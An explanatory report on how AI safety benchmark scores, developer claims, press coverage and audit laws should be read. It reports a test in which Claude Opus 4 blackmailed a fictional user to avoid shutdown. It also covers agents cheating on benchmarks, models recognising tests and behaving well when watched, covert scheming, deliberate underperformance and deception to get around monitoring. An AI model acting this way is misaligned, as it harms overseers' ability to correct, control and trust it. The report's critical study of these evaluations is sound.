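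Small differences near the top mean little in either ranking. If every Gray Swan scenario had five runs, Astra's 0.8% would be a single cheating run out of 125, and Opus's 4.1% would be about five. Some scenarios had more runs (Beam did one of them 44 times), but the number of incidents behind the best scores must be small. In CheatBench, Opus 5.5's 11% is an average across ten categories. It cheated in 62% of the mathematics episodes and in none of the tasks in five other categories. A company choosing a programming agent would find GPT-6 Sol tied with Opus 5.5 at 0% in that category, despite GPT-6 Sol's 72% overall. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent "did not take the opportunities we planted".

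### What the defences cost

Keeping the prompts private is the obvious defence against training on the test. Gray Swan keeps all its test items private, and MLCommons keeps half of AILuminate's private. Scale AI ranks models on a private set of 500 MASK examples and has published another set made the same way, so a model that scores much higher on the public set was probably trained on it.

Outsiders can't check a hidden test. They can read CheatBench's prompts and object that the jigsaw checker is unfair, but they can't inspect Gray Swan's private items, even though the company publishes its results for others to examine and says it wants evidence that people can challenge. Gray Swan also sells testing to AI companies, so readers depend partly on its statements that it funds the public tests itself and has a policy on conflicts of interest. However, any developer can now train a model on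 CheatBench's public prompts. Hiding prompts also doesn't fix a biased scoring rule, and a model may recognise a test it has never seen.

Replacing the prompts regularly makes memorised answers useless, but it also makes scores harder to compare over time. In September 2026 Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* reported CheatBench's first results, in which Astra had the lowest rate, 48.2%. In the later table Astra is fourth, with 47%. Opus 5.5 is new to the list, but Fable 5.1 was behind Astra in the first results and is now just ahead of it. A reader who saw only the rankings might think Astra had got worse. Running the old and new versions of the test on the same few models would show how much of a change came from the test, but it would mean doing part of the work twice.

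Realistic scenarios give a model fewer signs that it is being tested, and their results are more likely to carry over to real use. But they are harder to score, because the judge has to understand what the user wanted. Reading an existing proof, for example, is ordinary research in one assignment and cheating in another. Longer tasks also need more computing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that accurate tests of models' hacking skills were becoming too expensive to build, and that some testers had only days with a new model before its release, down from weeks.

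## How do developers, buyers and the press read safety scores?

*Building strong safety evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that somebody built. The paper adds that such a claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

When Anthropic calls a chatbot safer than the last version, it is describing how the chatbot did on a list of test prompts. A parent who hears this will probably take it as a prediction about her son's next conversation with the chatbot. That prediction can be wrong even if nobody trained on the test and the evaluator model made no mistakes, because the test may measure the wrong thing.

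Anthropic's own example, reported by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (2026), is a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm. It could do well on a test that counts refusals, yet never offer support or direct anyone to human help. The company wrote that when a user is in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure".

Suppose 100 people who are thinking about suicide write to a chatbot. The old version refuses to discuss the subject with 70 and gives the other 30 a kind reply and a crisis line number. The new version refuses all 100. If the test counts every answer except a refusal as a failure, the failure rate falls from 30% to zero. The company can truthfully call the new version safer in Anthropic's sense, although 30 people who would have got some help now get none.

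A safety score also depends on whether the test counts single replies or whole conversations. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* repeats Anthropic's example of a user who disguises a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative looking for a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, so the model has to detect where the conversation is going. Under Anthropic's method, one inappropriate response fails the whole conversation. A model with an independent 2% chance of failing on each reply would fail about 18% of ten-reply conversations. A customer who compared one company's 2% per reply with another's 18% per conversation might think the second chatbot far more dangerous, when the two could be equally safe.

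Developers have known about such problems for years. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) described many evaluation suites as limited indicators of safety. The company still uses safety tests to decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs, presumably because it has to decide somehow and a flawed test is better than none.

### What developers conclude from their tests

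A score starts to matter outside the laboratory when a developer bases a claim about risk or release on it. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) traces this step in documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Three claims Anthropic has made since autumn 2025 differ considerably in how far they go beyond the measurements.

The most modest claim concerned Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic called its "most aligned model yet". Tangermann, in *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble* (2025), sets this beside the system card's warning that the model recognised many of the tests as tests and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation". The claim only compares Anthropic's models with one another, so it would still hold if recognising tests had inflated all their scores equally. Anthropic suggested that earlier versions might also have recognised the tests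 and played along, but nobody knows whether the effect was the same size, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

Anthropic made a much bolder claim about Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Redwood Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model likely "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Anthropic said it was only "moderately confident" of this.

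Redwood calls the support for this conclusion a reliability claim, meaning a claim that the assessment would have found such a propensity if the model had it. This corresponds to the share of flawed systems that the benchmark caught in the earlier example of 100 chatbots, where the value of a pass depended heavily on that share. Redwood argues that the available evidence does not strongly support a high catch rate. Some of the evidence comes from auditing games, in which one team trains a model with a hidden flaw and another tries to find it, but success at finding planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that arise on their own. METR, which is not a developer, also relied on reliability claims in its first report on frontier risks.

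In November 2026 Anthropic judged the misalignment risk of Claude Mythos 5.2 "low". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), tentatively agrees but complains that nobody can see how the numbers lead to the verdicts. His clearest example is Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a biology threshold. That decision involved tests of what the model can do, rather than how often it misbehaves, but the step from number to verdict is the same.

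In the exercises Mowshowitz quotes, 32 participants worked on one of two scenarios with the model's help, and 27 of them said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz accepts that the threshold had not been crossed and asks what higher number would have crossed it. Without an answer, outsiders can't check the verdict.

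OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses more careful wording, describing outside tests as "additional evidence" for claims about capabilities and safeguards. A reader can hold a developer to that standard by asking what other evidence supports its claims.

It also helps to ask which product the company tested. Anthropic's guidance on evaluations advises against testing a model through the API, which other companies' software uses to connect to the model, when the claim is about a consumer chatbot, which has its own instructions and safeguards. A parent reading a developer's report on how its model handles suicidal users, such as Anthropic's for Claude, needs the result for the app her son uses.

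### What benchmark makers know about their users

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry at the time. Their benchmarks measured things such as bias, toxicity and mental health. The interviewees thought a benchmark should, in principle, help developers track progress and let outsiders compare companies.

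The benchmark developers often didn't know whether anyone used their work. One had put his benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but couldn't say whether other developers had adopted it. Even two people who had tailored or piloted benchmarks with clients lacked information about wider use.

The interviewees in industry did not rely on published benchmarks to evaluate deployed products. They described constantly changing internal tests that drew on red teams, logs of real conversations and user feedback. Those sources can supply much of the information that a fixed list of prompts lacks, including how often people ask about a hazard and what they do when the chatbot refuses. If this is common, a published benchmark score may influence a company's decisions less than any of its other evidence.

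Two of the five were openly sceptical. One said that companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign", and that a good score has no clear consequence except letting a company declare its product okay. Another worried about "a false sense" of safety because she had often found the benchmarks "quite lacking". But she also thought that a test designed by somebody else could help hold a developer to account in a way that the developer's own tests can't.

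Five interviews can't show how common any of this is. Even if half of all benchmark makers in industry relied on published tests, four chosen at random would all say they didn't about one time in 16. Li and colleagues didn't choose their interviewees at random but recruited them through their own contacts and social media, and they caution that people may describe their work flatteringly. The interviews do show that some people who build these tests have serious doubts about them.

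However, companies rarely show their internal tests to outsiders. A public benchmark may match the product poorly, but a customer can at least read how it works and complain. Li and colleagues ask companies to publish general descriptions of their internal methods, and want researchers to treat internal tests and public benchmarks as complementary.

### What buyers can learn from a score

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed people who use AI benchmarks in their work or have decided not to. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the study, these practitioners generally knew that the benchmarks were limited and often considered them insufficient for making decisions. Many had developed their own tests, which they thought were more relevant.

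This is evidence that not everyone misreads safety scores. Hardy and colleagues were more worried about the scores themselves. They concluded that marketing materials may attach a lot of meaning to a number that is little help in making a practical decision. A score of 80 is better than a score of 70, but the difference helps a buyer only if the benchmark's designers had the buyer's kind of use in mind. They thought that people would still need to evaluate the system even with an ideal benchmark.

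This is only limited reassurance, because people who work with benchmarks are the most likely to have seen one go wrong. A purchasing manager at a bank who has a week to fill in the "safety" column on a list of approved suppliers may be less likely to question a score.

Even a careful buyer may find it hard to compare the scores that developers choose to publish. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained in *HELM Safety* that developers reported results on a narrow and idiosyncratic selection of tests. They cite a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. In response, they ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models and published the results.

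Standard results are easier to compare, and also easier to reuse. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, took HELM Safety's scores as an indicator for comparing companies in *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). The highest possible score is 1. The last column of this table is a new calculation from the institute's figures:

| Model | Average of all five tests | HarmBench | Average of the other four |
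|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Nearly all the difference between the models comes from HarmBench, which tests whether they refuse harmful requests. They are almost tied on the other four tests, which include one for social bias and one for refusing harmless requests. Grok-4 scored less than half as much as GPT-5 on HarmBench, but its average of 0.84 looks only a little worse than GPT-5's 0.98. Averaging the five tests hides most of the HarmBench gap, which someone choosing a model for the public would want to know about.

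The institute used one model to represent each company, so a reader may take Grok-4's result as a judgement on its developer, xAI. Two of the eight companies, Alibaba and Z.ai, had no result because HELM had not evaluated the models that represented them. Readers can easily misread a missing result as a failure or a clean record.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, introduced a newer score for buyers, the Safety Index, in *Toward a safer future* (December 2026). The index is meant to help "users and decision-makers" choose the models best suited to their use cases. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks. The company also drew up a list of risks with Nvidia, Microsoft and other partners.

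The index does correct a fault of AILuminate, which doesn't test for false refusals. A model scores higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. But a single number can hide the trade-off between the two. Suppose the score were a weighted average in which refusals counted twice as much. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 80, and so would a model that refused 75% and answered 90%. Yet the first would refuse 40% of harmless requests, while the second would respond to 25% of harmful ones.

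Artificial Analysis says the first version of its index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. It omits bias, manipulation and data privacy because the right response depends on judgement or context. This makes the test easier to score, but the bank would want to check early on whether a model discloses personal data, and Artificial Analysis has put that off to a later version. So the index could help the bank rule out a model that readily assists with weapons or cyberattacks, but it couldn't help the bank decide which of the remaining models to trust with its customers' details.

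The index also tests open-weight models without safety filters, because anyone can download and run these models, and a determined attacker could remove the filters. A bank that runs such a model behind a good filter would have a safer system than the score suggests. For commercial models, the testers used the makers' own services. The ranking is therefore a better guide to what an attacker could get from each model than to which one a bank should install.

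### What reporters keep and leave out

Trade coverage of AILuminate's launch in December 2024 was fairly restrained. AIwire reported that the benchmark was limited to near-term product hazards, and insideHPC mentioned that it would keep changing. The strongest encouragement to act on the results came later, in MLCommons's own press release for version 1.1. However, two trade publications are a small sample, and their readers probably know what a benchmark is.

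General readers are more likely to have heard about a model that failed a test. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* (2025) describes the reaction to an Anthropic experiment that gave AI models access to a fictional user's emails. The emails showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, and one headline read "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed".

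According to Transformer, most of the coverage did not emphasise that the researchers had deliberately and repeatedly tried to produce blackmail. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said that if a model planned to email the chief executive, they would add a line to the prompt saying he was on a plane. They kept closing off the model's other options in this way. The experiment showed that the model could blackmail someone under those conditions. The headline could easily lead readers to think it usually does this when someone tries to switch it off, which is the same mistake as treating a pass as proof of safety, in the opposite direction.

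Researchers share the blame for this with reporters. Lynch said the aim was to create a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" to teach people about the risks. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised studies of this general kind for lacking control conditions and for exaggerated interpretations. Researchers often supply the interpretation that a newspaper then shortens.

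A single article can report one result well and another badly. Tangermann gave Anthropic's doubts about Sonnet 4.5 more space than its boast. In the same article, he wrote that an attempt by OpenAI and Apollo Research to train models out of scheming had "backfired" by teaching them to scheme more covertly. But the measured rate of covert actions fell sharply in that study. The models' awareness of being tested is a reason to doubt the improvement, though it doesn't show that the training made things worse.

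In August 2026 Axios (2026) ran the headline "Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk". OpenAI told Axios that the report "shows encouraging progress" and that the company had more work under way, and Google said that its Gemini model "continues to improve". These claims of improvement would also be true of a chatbot that used to miss half of the people at risk and now misses a third. A parent would need to know how many it still misses, which a headline about progress doesn't tell them.

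Warnings can get into headlines too. Ryan's report on Anthropic's post had the word "misleading" in its title and explained refusal rates, long conversations and statistical uncertainty. It helped that the warning was the post's main news. When a company announces a new model, the warning is usually somewhere in a long system card, where a reporter has to look for it.

All this evidence about the public is anecdotal. Headlines show what reporters wrote, and the interviews by Hardy, Li and their colleagues were with people who know the field, so neither shows what an ordinary reader concludes from the word "Good" beside a chatbot's name. To find out, researchers could show one group the grade alone and another the failure rate, the reference system's rate and a sentence on what the test left out. They could then ask everyone whether they would follow the chatbot's advice about a medicine,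 or let a 14-year-old use it alone. The longer version might not help, since some people may find a failure rate of 1.4% alarming and others may skip the sentence about scope. If both groups gave similar answers, a clearer label would do little to prevent misreading.

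## Do laws and public bodies accept benchmark scores as proof of safety?

Under the main AI laws in the European Union, Illinois and California, a good safety benchmark score does not give a company permission to sell a chatbot or protect the company in court if the chatbot hurts somebody. Some of these laws require tests, and a company can use benchmark results as part of its evidence.

### High-risk systems in the EU

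The EU's AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for high-risk AI systems and another for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those that help employers choose staff or help banks decide who gets a loan. A bank's customer service chatbot would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company that supplies the system, called the provider, must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, along with the measure it used. The article also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but it doesn't name one or set a pass mark. Under Article 9, the provider must test the system against measures and thresholds that it chose beforehand to suit the system's purpose. A benchmark could be one of those tests, but the provider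 would still have to manage risks, check its training data and arrange for human oversight, whatever the score.

Before selling the system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements and put the CE marking on it. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider does the assessment itself by reviewing its own quality management and technical documents. An outside body takes part in some cases, such as certain biometric systems. The CE marking on a recruitment tool is therefore usually the provider's own declaration, without third-party certification, although buyers may assume that someone independent has checked any product with the marking.

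A provider can more easily show that its system complies with the law by following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission can also write common specifications with the same effect. Article 42 adds two narrower presumptions, one for systems trained and tested on data from the setting where people will use them, and one for systems with a recognised cybersecurity certificate. No benchmark score creates such a presumption under any of these provisions.

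A score could gain that effect indirectly. Suppose a harmonised standard on accuracy allowed a system to make errors on at most 2% of a particular test set. A provider would need to pass that test to benefit from the presumption, which would cover only accuracy. The provider would still have to show that the people overseeing the system could understand its output.

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law known as the Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery.

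### General-purpose models in the EU

Benchmarks also appear in the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the large models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build and others adapt. The Act imposes extra duties on models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model is that capable if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk based on criteria in Annex XIII, which include how many users the model has and how it performs on benchmarks and other evaluations of its capabilities.

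These benchmarks measure capability, and a high score on them brings a developer more duties. The Act lets a developer whose model is over the threshold argue that the model does not pose systemic risks, and poor capability scores could support that argument. This is one place in the Act where a test result might reduce a developer's obligations, and it gives the developer a reason to want a low score.

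Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. A benchmark score would cover only part of the evaluation duty.

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. Until a harmonised standard exists, developers can use the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, to demonstrate compliance. Its safety chapter lists benchmarks as one method among several, alongside red teaming and experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Developers who sign the code commit to making a serious effort to draw out a model's full abilities, allowing for the possibility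 that it underperforms on purpose, and adding a safety margin before they decide whether a risk is acceptable. In most cases they also need independent outside evaluators. The code states that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

### What American auditors have to examine

Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, and six companies signed an accord with the White House in September. In all of these texts an outside party mostly examines how a company manages risk:

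| | What the outside party examines | Could benchmark results suffice? | Effect of a favourable finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether a large developer followed the law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, and the quality of its internal controls | No, though the auditor may need to see them | It supports a claim of compliance with those rules |
| California SB 813 | The risks of an AI system, or the internal controls needed to comply with state law | For an assessment of risks, this depends on the methods the state accepts | A court may consider the audit, but it is not conclusive |
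| California AB 1405 | The internal controls needed to comply with state law | No | The company gets a signed report, and the state endorses nobody |
| White House accord | Whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work | The accord specifies no testing method | None in law |

### Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of the developers of the most capable models, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect in 2027 and the audits start in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It applies to developers with annual revenues above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train.

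The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon. Each developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, and must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. Benchmark scores may well appear in these summaries, but the Act does not specify which tests to use or what results are acceptable.

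Each year an auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with these rules, and assesses its internal controls in detail. Suppose a developer's framework allows it to release any model that gives usable weapons instructions in response to fewer than one in 1,000 test prompts. The developer measures a rate of one in 2,000 and releases the model. The auditor can confirm that the developer followed its own framework without deciding whether one in 1,000 was a sensible limit or whether the prompts resembled what a terrorist would type. A good auditor might raise both points in the recommendations, but the Act doesn't make the audit a second safety test of the model.

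The lead auditor has to sign the report, "certifying the results of the audit". The auditor is certifying the findings about compliance and controls, not the model itself. The section that creates the audit does not make a favourable report a licence to release a model or a defence against a lawsuit.

The auditor has more independence and access than most people who run benchmarks. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, although the developer is allowed to restrict copying and even note-taking to protect its secrets. The public gets a summary and a redacted report.

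The Act may also discourage developers from overstating what their scores prove. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are made reasonably and in good faith. If a developer announced that having no failures on AdvBench proved its model couldn't help anyone build a nerve agent, the state would have a decent argument that the announcement was misleading, because a test with no failures can't rule out rare ones.

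### California's change of mind

Lawmakers rewrote California's SB 813 as a plan for private organisations to certify AI models and applications as safe, and then changed the plan several times. The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) differ mainly in what a developer would gain from certification.

Suppose a chatbot tells a man to mix two cleaning products, the fumes injure him and he sues the developer. The first AI version would have given the developer an affirmative defence, allowing it to escape liability by proving that one of these organisations had certified the chatbot at the time. The next version weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, so the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the man proved otherwise.

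The bill that became law has neither. A court may treat an audit under a recognised standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The man's lawyers could argue that the auditor never tested advice about household chemicals, and the court could give the audit little weight.

The earlier versions would have come closest to treating test results as proof of safety. Each private organisation would have written its own requirements, subject to state approval of its plan, and withdrawn certificates from models that no longer met them. If an organisation had relied heavily on a benchmark, the score could have decided whether an injured person won damages. The drafts didn't require organisations to rely on benchmarks, and they expected plans for dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks and models that escape control. But they would have given companies a strong financial reason to choose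 whichever organisation was easiest to satisfy.

Another abandoned version would have had a state commission write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The definition of an audit also narrowed, from assessing whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security to assessing the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that the company needs to comply with state law.

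Under the final law, the state will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Applicants must list the benchmarks and other methods they propose to use. The state could reject an applicant that planned to rely on a single weak test, but it doesn't have to, because the law does not rank methods or set a minimum. No company has to hire a verifier, and the law states that it is not an endorsement of any AI system. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, sounded more hopeful in a California State Senate press release, which said independent evaluations would "help ensure that the technology remains safe and beneficial".

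Under the companion law, AB 1405, anyone who audits a company's compliance controls for AI must register with the state from 2029. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also requires auditors to explain the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods. Many benchmark makers would find that requirement demanding, since Bean and colleagues found that they often offer no evidence of construct validity.

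Auditors must also describe what they did not assess, and any important gaps in the evidence or in their access. This puts the limitations in the same document as the favourable finding, where a reader is more likely to see them than in a technical appendix. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's reporting rules instead.

Registration itself might mislead people. Auditors have to show their registration number in all their advertising, but the notice that registration isn't an endorsement goes on a government website, so a small company looking for an auditor will see the number first.

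### The White House accord

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will then assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A committee of each company's board will receive the reports.

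The companies agreed to meet and develop standards, but the accord does not appoint a common auditor or require a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could therefore both announce successful audits after doing very different amounts of work.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the commitments should give people more confidence that the companies' technology "will work as intended". That claim goes beyond what the outside auditors will check. Suppose a company has an alarm for AI agents that try to break out of their test environment. An auditor can set off the alarm and confirm that an engineer responds within ten minutes. This is useful, and no list of prompts would reveal it. But the test doesn't show how often the agents try to break out, or whether they sometimes do so without setting off the alarm.

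*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) warned that when an AI system is too difficult to audit directly, auditors may be able to vouch only for the developer's internal controls, while the public expects them to vouch for the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that audits could also become a "checkbox exercise". As one remedy, it suggests that a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access and check whether it gets the same result.

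### What government testers claim

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, stated that the institute was not a regulator and would not use its evaluations to designate any system as safe. The available methods weren't good enough to establish that a system was safe. The institute has tested more than 30 of the most capable models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and it tells developers what it finds.

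Its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was similarly cautious when the two institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. They described their findings as preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

CAISI has been less reserved about bad results. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), it reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, cited the evaluation as evidence that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Officials were relying on benchmark scores here, but to argue that a product was unsafe. A 94% failure rate is good evidence of a serious weakness. The 8% rate is much weaker evidence that the American models are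 secure, because a more skilled attacker might have used a different jailbreak for each of them. The comparison also suited a government that wanted people to buy American, so the testers' choice of jailbreak deserves scrutiny.

In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the US government early access to their newest models, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Because the scheme is voluntary, it does not require developers to get a favourable test result before releasing a model.

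Singapore's AI Verify combines a toolkit that companies can run on their own AI systems with a questionnaire about how they manage those systems. The toolkit measures properties such as robustness and bias. The organisation behind it tells users that the toolkit doesn't set ethical standards and that a tested system may still have risks or biases. A company can show its report to customers, but the report is not a government safety certificate.

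### A review of 21 laws and guidelines

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governments are asking for proof that tests can't provide. They examined 21 documents, including laws, voluntary guidelines, a United Nations resolution and companies' own safety frameworks. For each, they asked what access to a model an independent checker would need and whether checkers have that access.

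They rank access from sending prompts and reading the responses, through reading the developer's documents, up to examining the inside of the model. The "audit gap" is the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence a law calls for and the access outsiders normally get. A document is rated green if outsiders already have enough access, amber if special arrangements with the developer could close the gap, and red if the necessary access isn't in regular use.

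Their other term, "fragile assurance", describes a safety claim that outsiders can't reproduce under similar conditions or that goes further than its evidence allows. A developer that claims its model has no hidden goals because none showed up in testing would be offering fragile assurance, even if the claim were true.

The argument behind this is strong. A model that conceals a hidden goal during every test can produce the same results as a model with no such goal, so a regulator can't use those results to tell them apart. Seth and Sankarapu still consider testing adequate for showing that a model has some ability and for measuring narrower properties such as bias.

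Their survey of the documents is much weaker evidence. They checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text and relied on summaries for the rest. They graded 16 amber, three red and one a mixture of green and amber, and left the UN resolution ungraded. By the paper's own rule, eight of the amber documents should be green, because they assume only that a checker can send prompts and read responses, which outside testers can already do. They also graded SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable models, red, but graded four documents with the same access level amber.

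Seth and Sankarapu also make smaller mistakes. Their text refers to four red documents, but their table has three. They count a 2017 strategy from the United Arab Emirates among the instruments adopted after 2019. They also write that SB 53 dropped civil penalties, but the law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The biggest difficulty is what the laws require. For SB 53, Seth and Sankarapu start from a duty to publish a report on catastrophic risk and infer that developers must be able to show, among other things, that a model has no hidden objectives. They mark the law red because nobody can verify this. But a law can require a company to describe its tests honestly without requiring those tests to prove that a model has no hidden objectives.

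The Illinois Act, which is too recent to be in the survey, requires developers to report certain kinds of deception by their models, but not to prove beforehand that a model would never deceive anyone. If a model deceives its developer outside a test to get around monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer must report it within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it happened.

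Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that regulators may deliberately require good procedures because certainty is unattainable. They reply that the wording of some laws still implies more assurance than those procedures can provide. That may be true of particular provisions, but their grades don't establish it. The paper makes a good case that behavioural tests can't rule out hidden goals, but its case that governments generally require proof that there are none is poor.

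Seth and Sankarapu propose that laws state explicitly what behavioural tests can show, and that outside evaluators get limited access to models' internal workings. They cite research in which a simple classifier, trained on a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. This is impressive, but if only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, the classifier would raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive response it caught. The researchers also had a level of access that outside evaluators rarely get. Seth and Sankarapu present the idea as a voluntary pilot, which seems appropriate.

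### Why officials want standard tests anyway

Regulators have good reasons to want common tests despite these problems. If each developer picks its own, it can choose the tests its model does best on, and an official who receives two reports can't compare them. The developer is also judging its own product. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) presents outside audits as a way to assure the public that companies deploy AI safely. SB 813 directs the state to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, to promote "consistency, comparability, and reliability".

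A standard test would also save work. An agency with a dozen technical staff can't design a new evaluation for every model, but it can ask each developer for the same results and investigate the ones that look unusual. Benchmarks are quite good for this kind of sorting. If nine models fail on about 1% of prompts and a tenth fails on 12%, the agency knows to investigate the tenth first, though it can't conclude that the other nine are safe.

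So far, officials have used scores to help classify models, to inform the public and to criticise a foreign competitor's products. None of the legal texts discussed here accepts a score on its own as proof that a system is safe. The danger is that a score could still come to serve as proof in practice. A harmonised standard could include a weak test, or an auditor could approve a framework in which one benchmark decides every release. An overworked official might also treat a verifier's favourable report as conclusive, although under the law it is only relevant. Whether any of this happens will depend largely on documents that standards bodies and state agencies have yet to write.

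## What rules say when a benchmark should not be used?

Psychologists have had written rules against misreading test scores for decades. Three American associations, AERA (education researchers), APA (psychologists) and NCME (measurement specialists), have jointly published *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* since 1966. It covers tests of people, such as school exams and anxiety questionnaires.

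The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. For example, evidence that a mathematics exam puts pupils in the right course does not show that the exam should be used to decide who moves up a year. The associations therefore call it incorrect to refer to "the validity of the test" without specifying the use.

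Under Standard 1.3, if nobody has evaluated a common or likely interpretation of the scores, or if the evidence contradicts it, test makers should make that clear. Potential users should also be "strongly cautioned about making unsupported interpretations". Because the rule covers likely interpretations as well as common ones, test makers have to anticipate how people will misread a score. If past experience suggests that people will use a test for the wrong decisions, the makers should warn against those decisions specifically.

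A bank that sees "Very Good" beside a chatbot's name is likely to think the chatbot is suitable for its customers. Under Standard 1.3, the benchmark's maker would have to tell the bank that nobody has shown that it is, and a general remark that no test is perfect wouldn't be enough.

Under Standard 1.4, anyone who interprets a score in a way that nobody has validated must justify the new interpretation and, if necessary, collect new evidence. The bank could still choose the chatbot, but it would first have to test the chatbot with its own system prompt and filter, or explain why it didn't need to.

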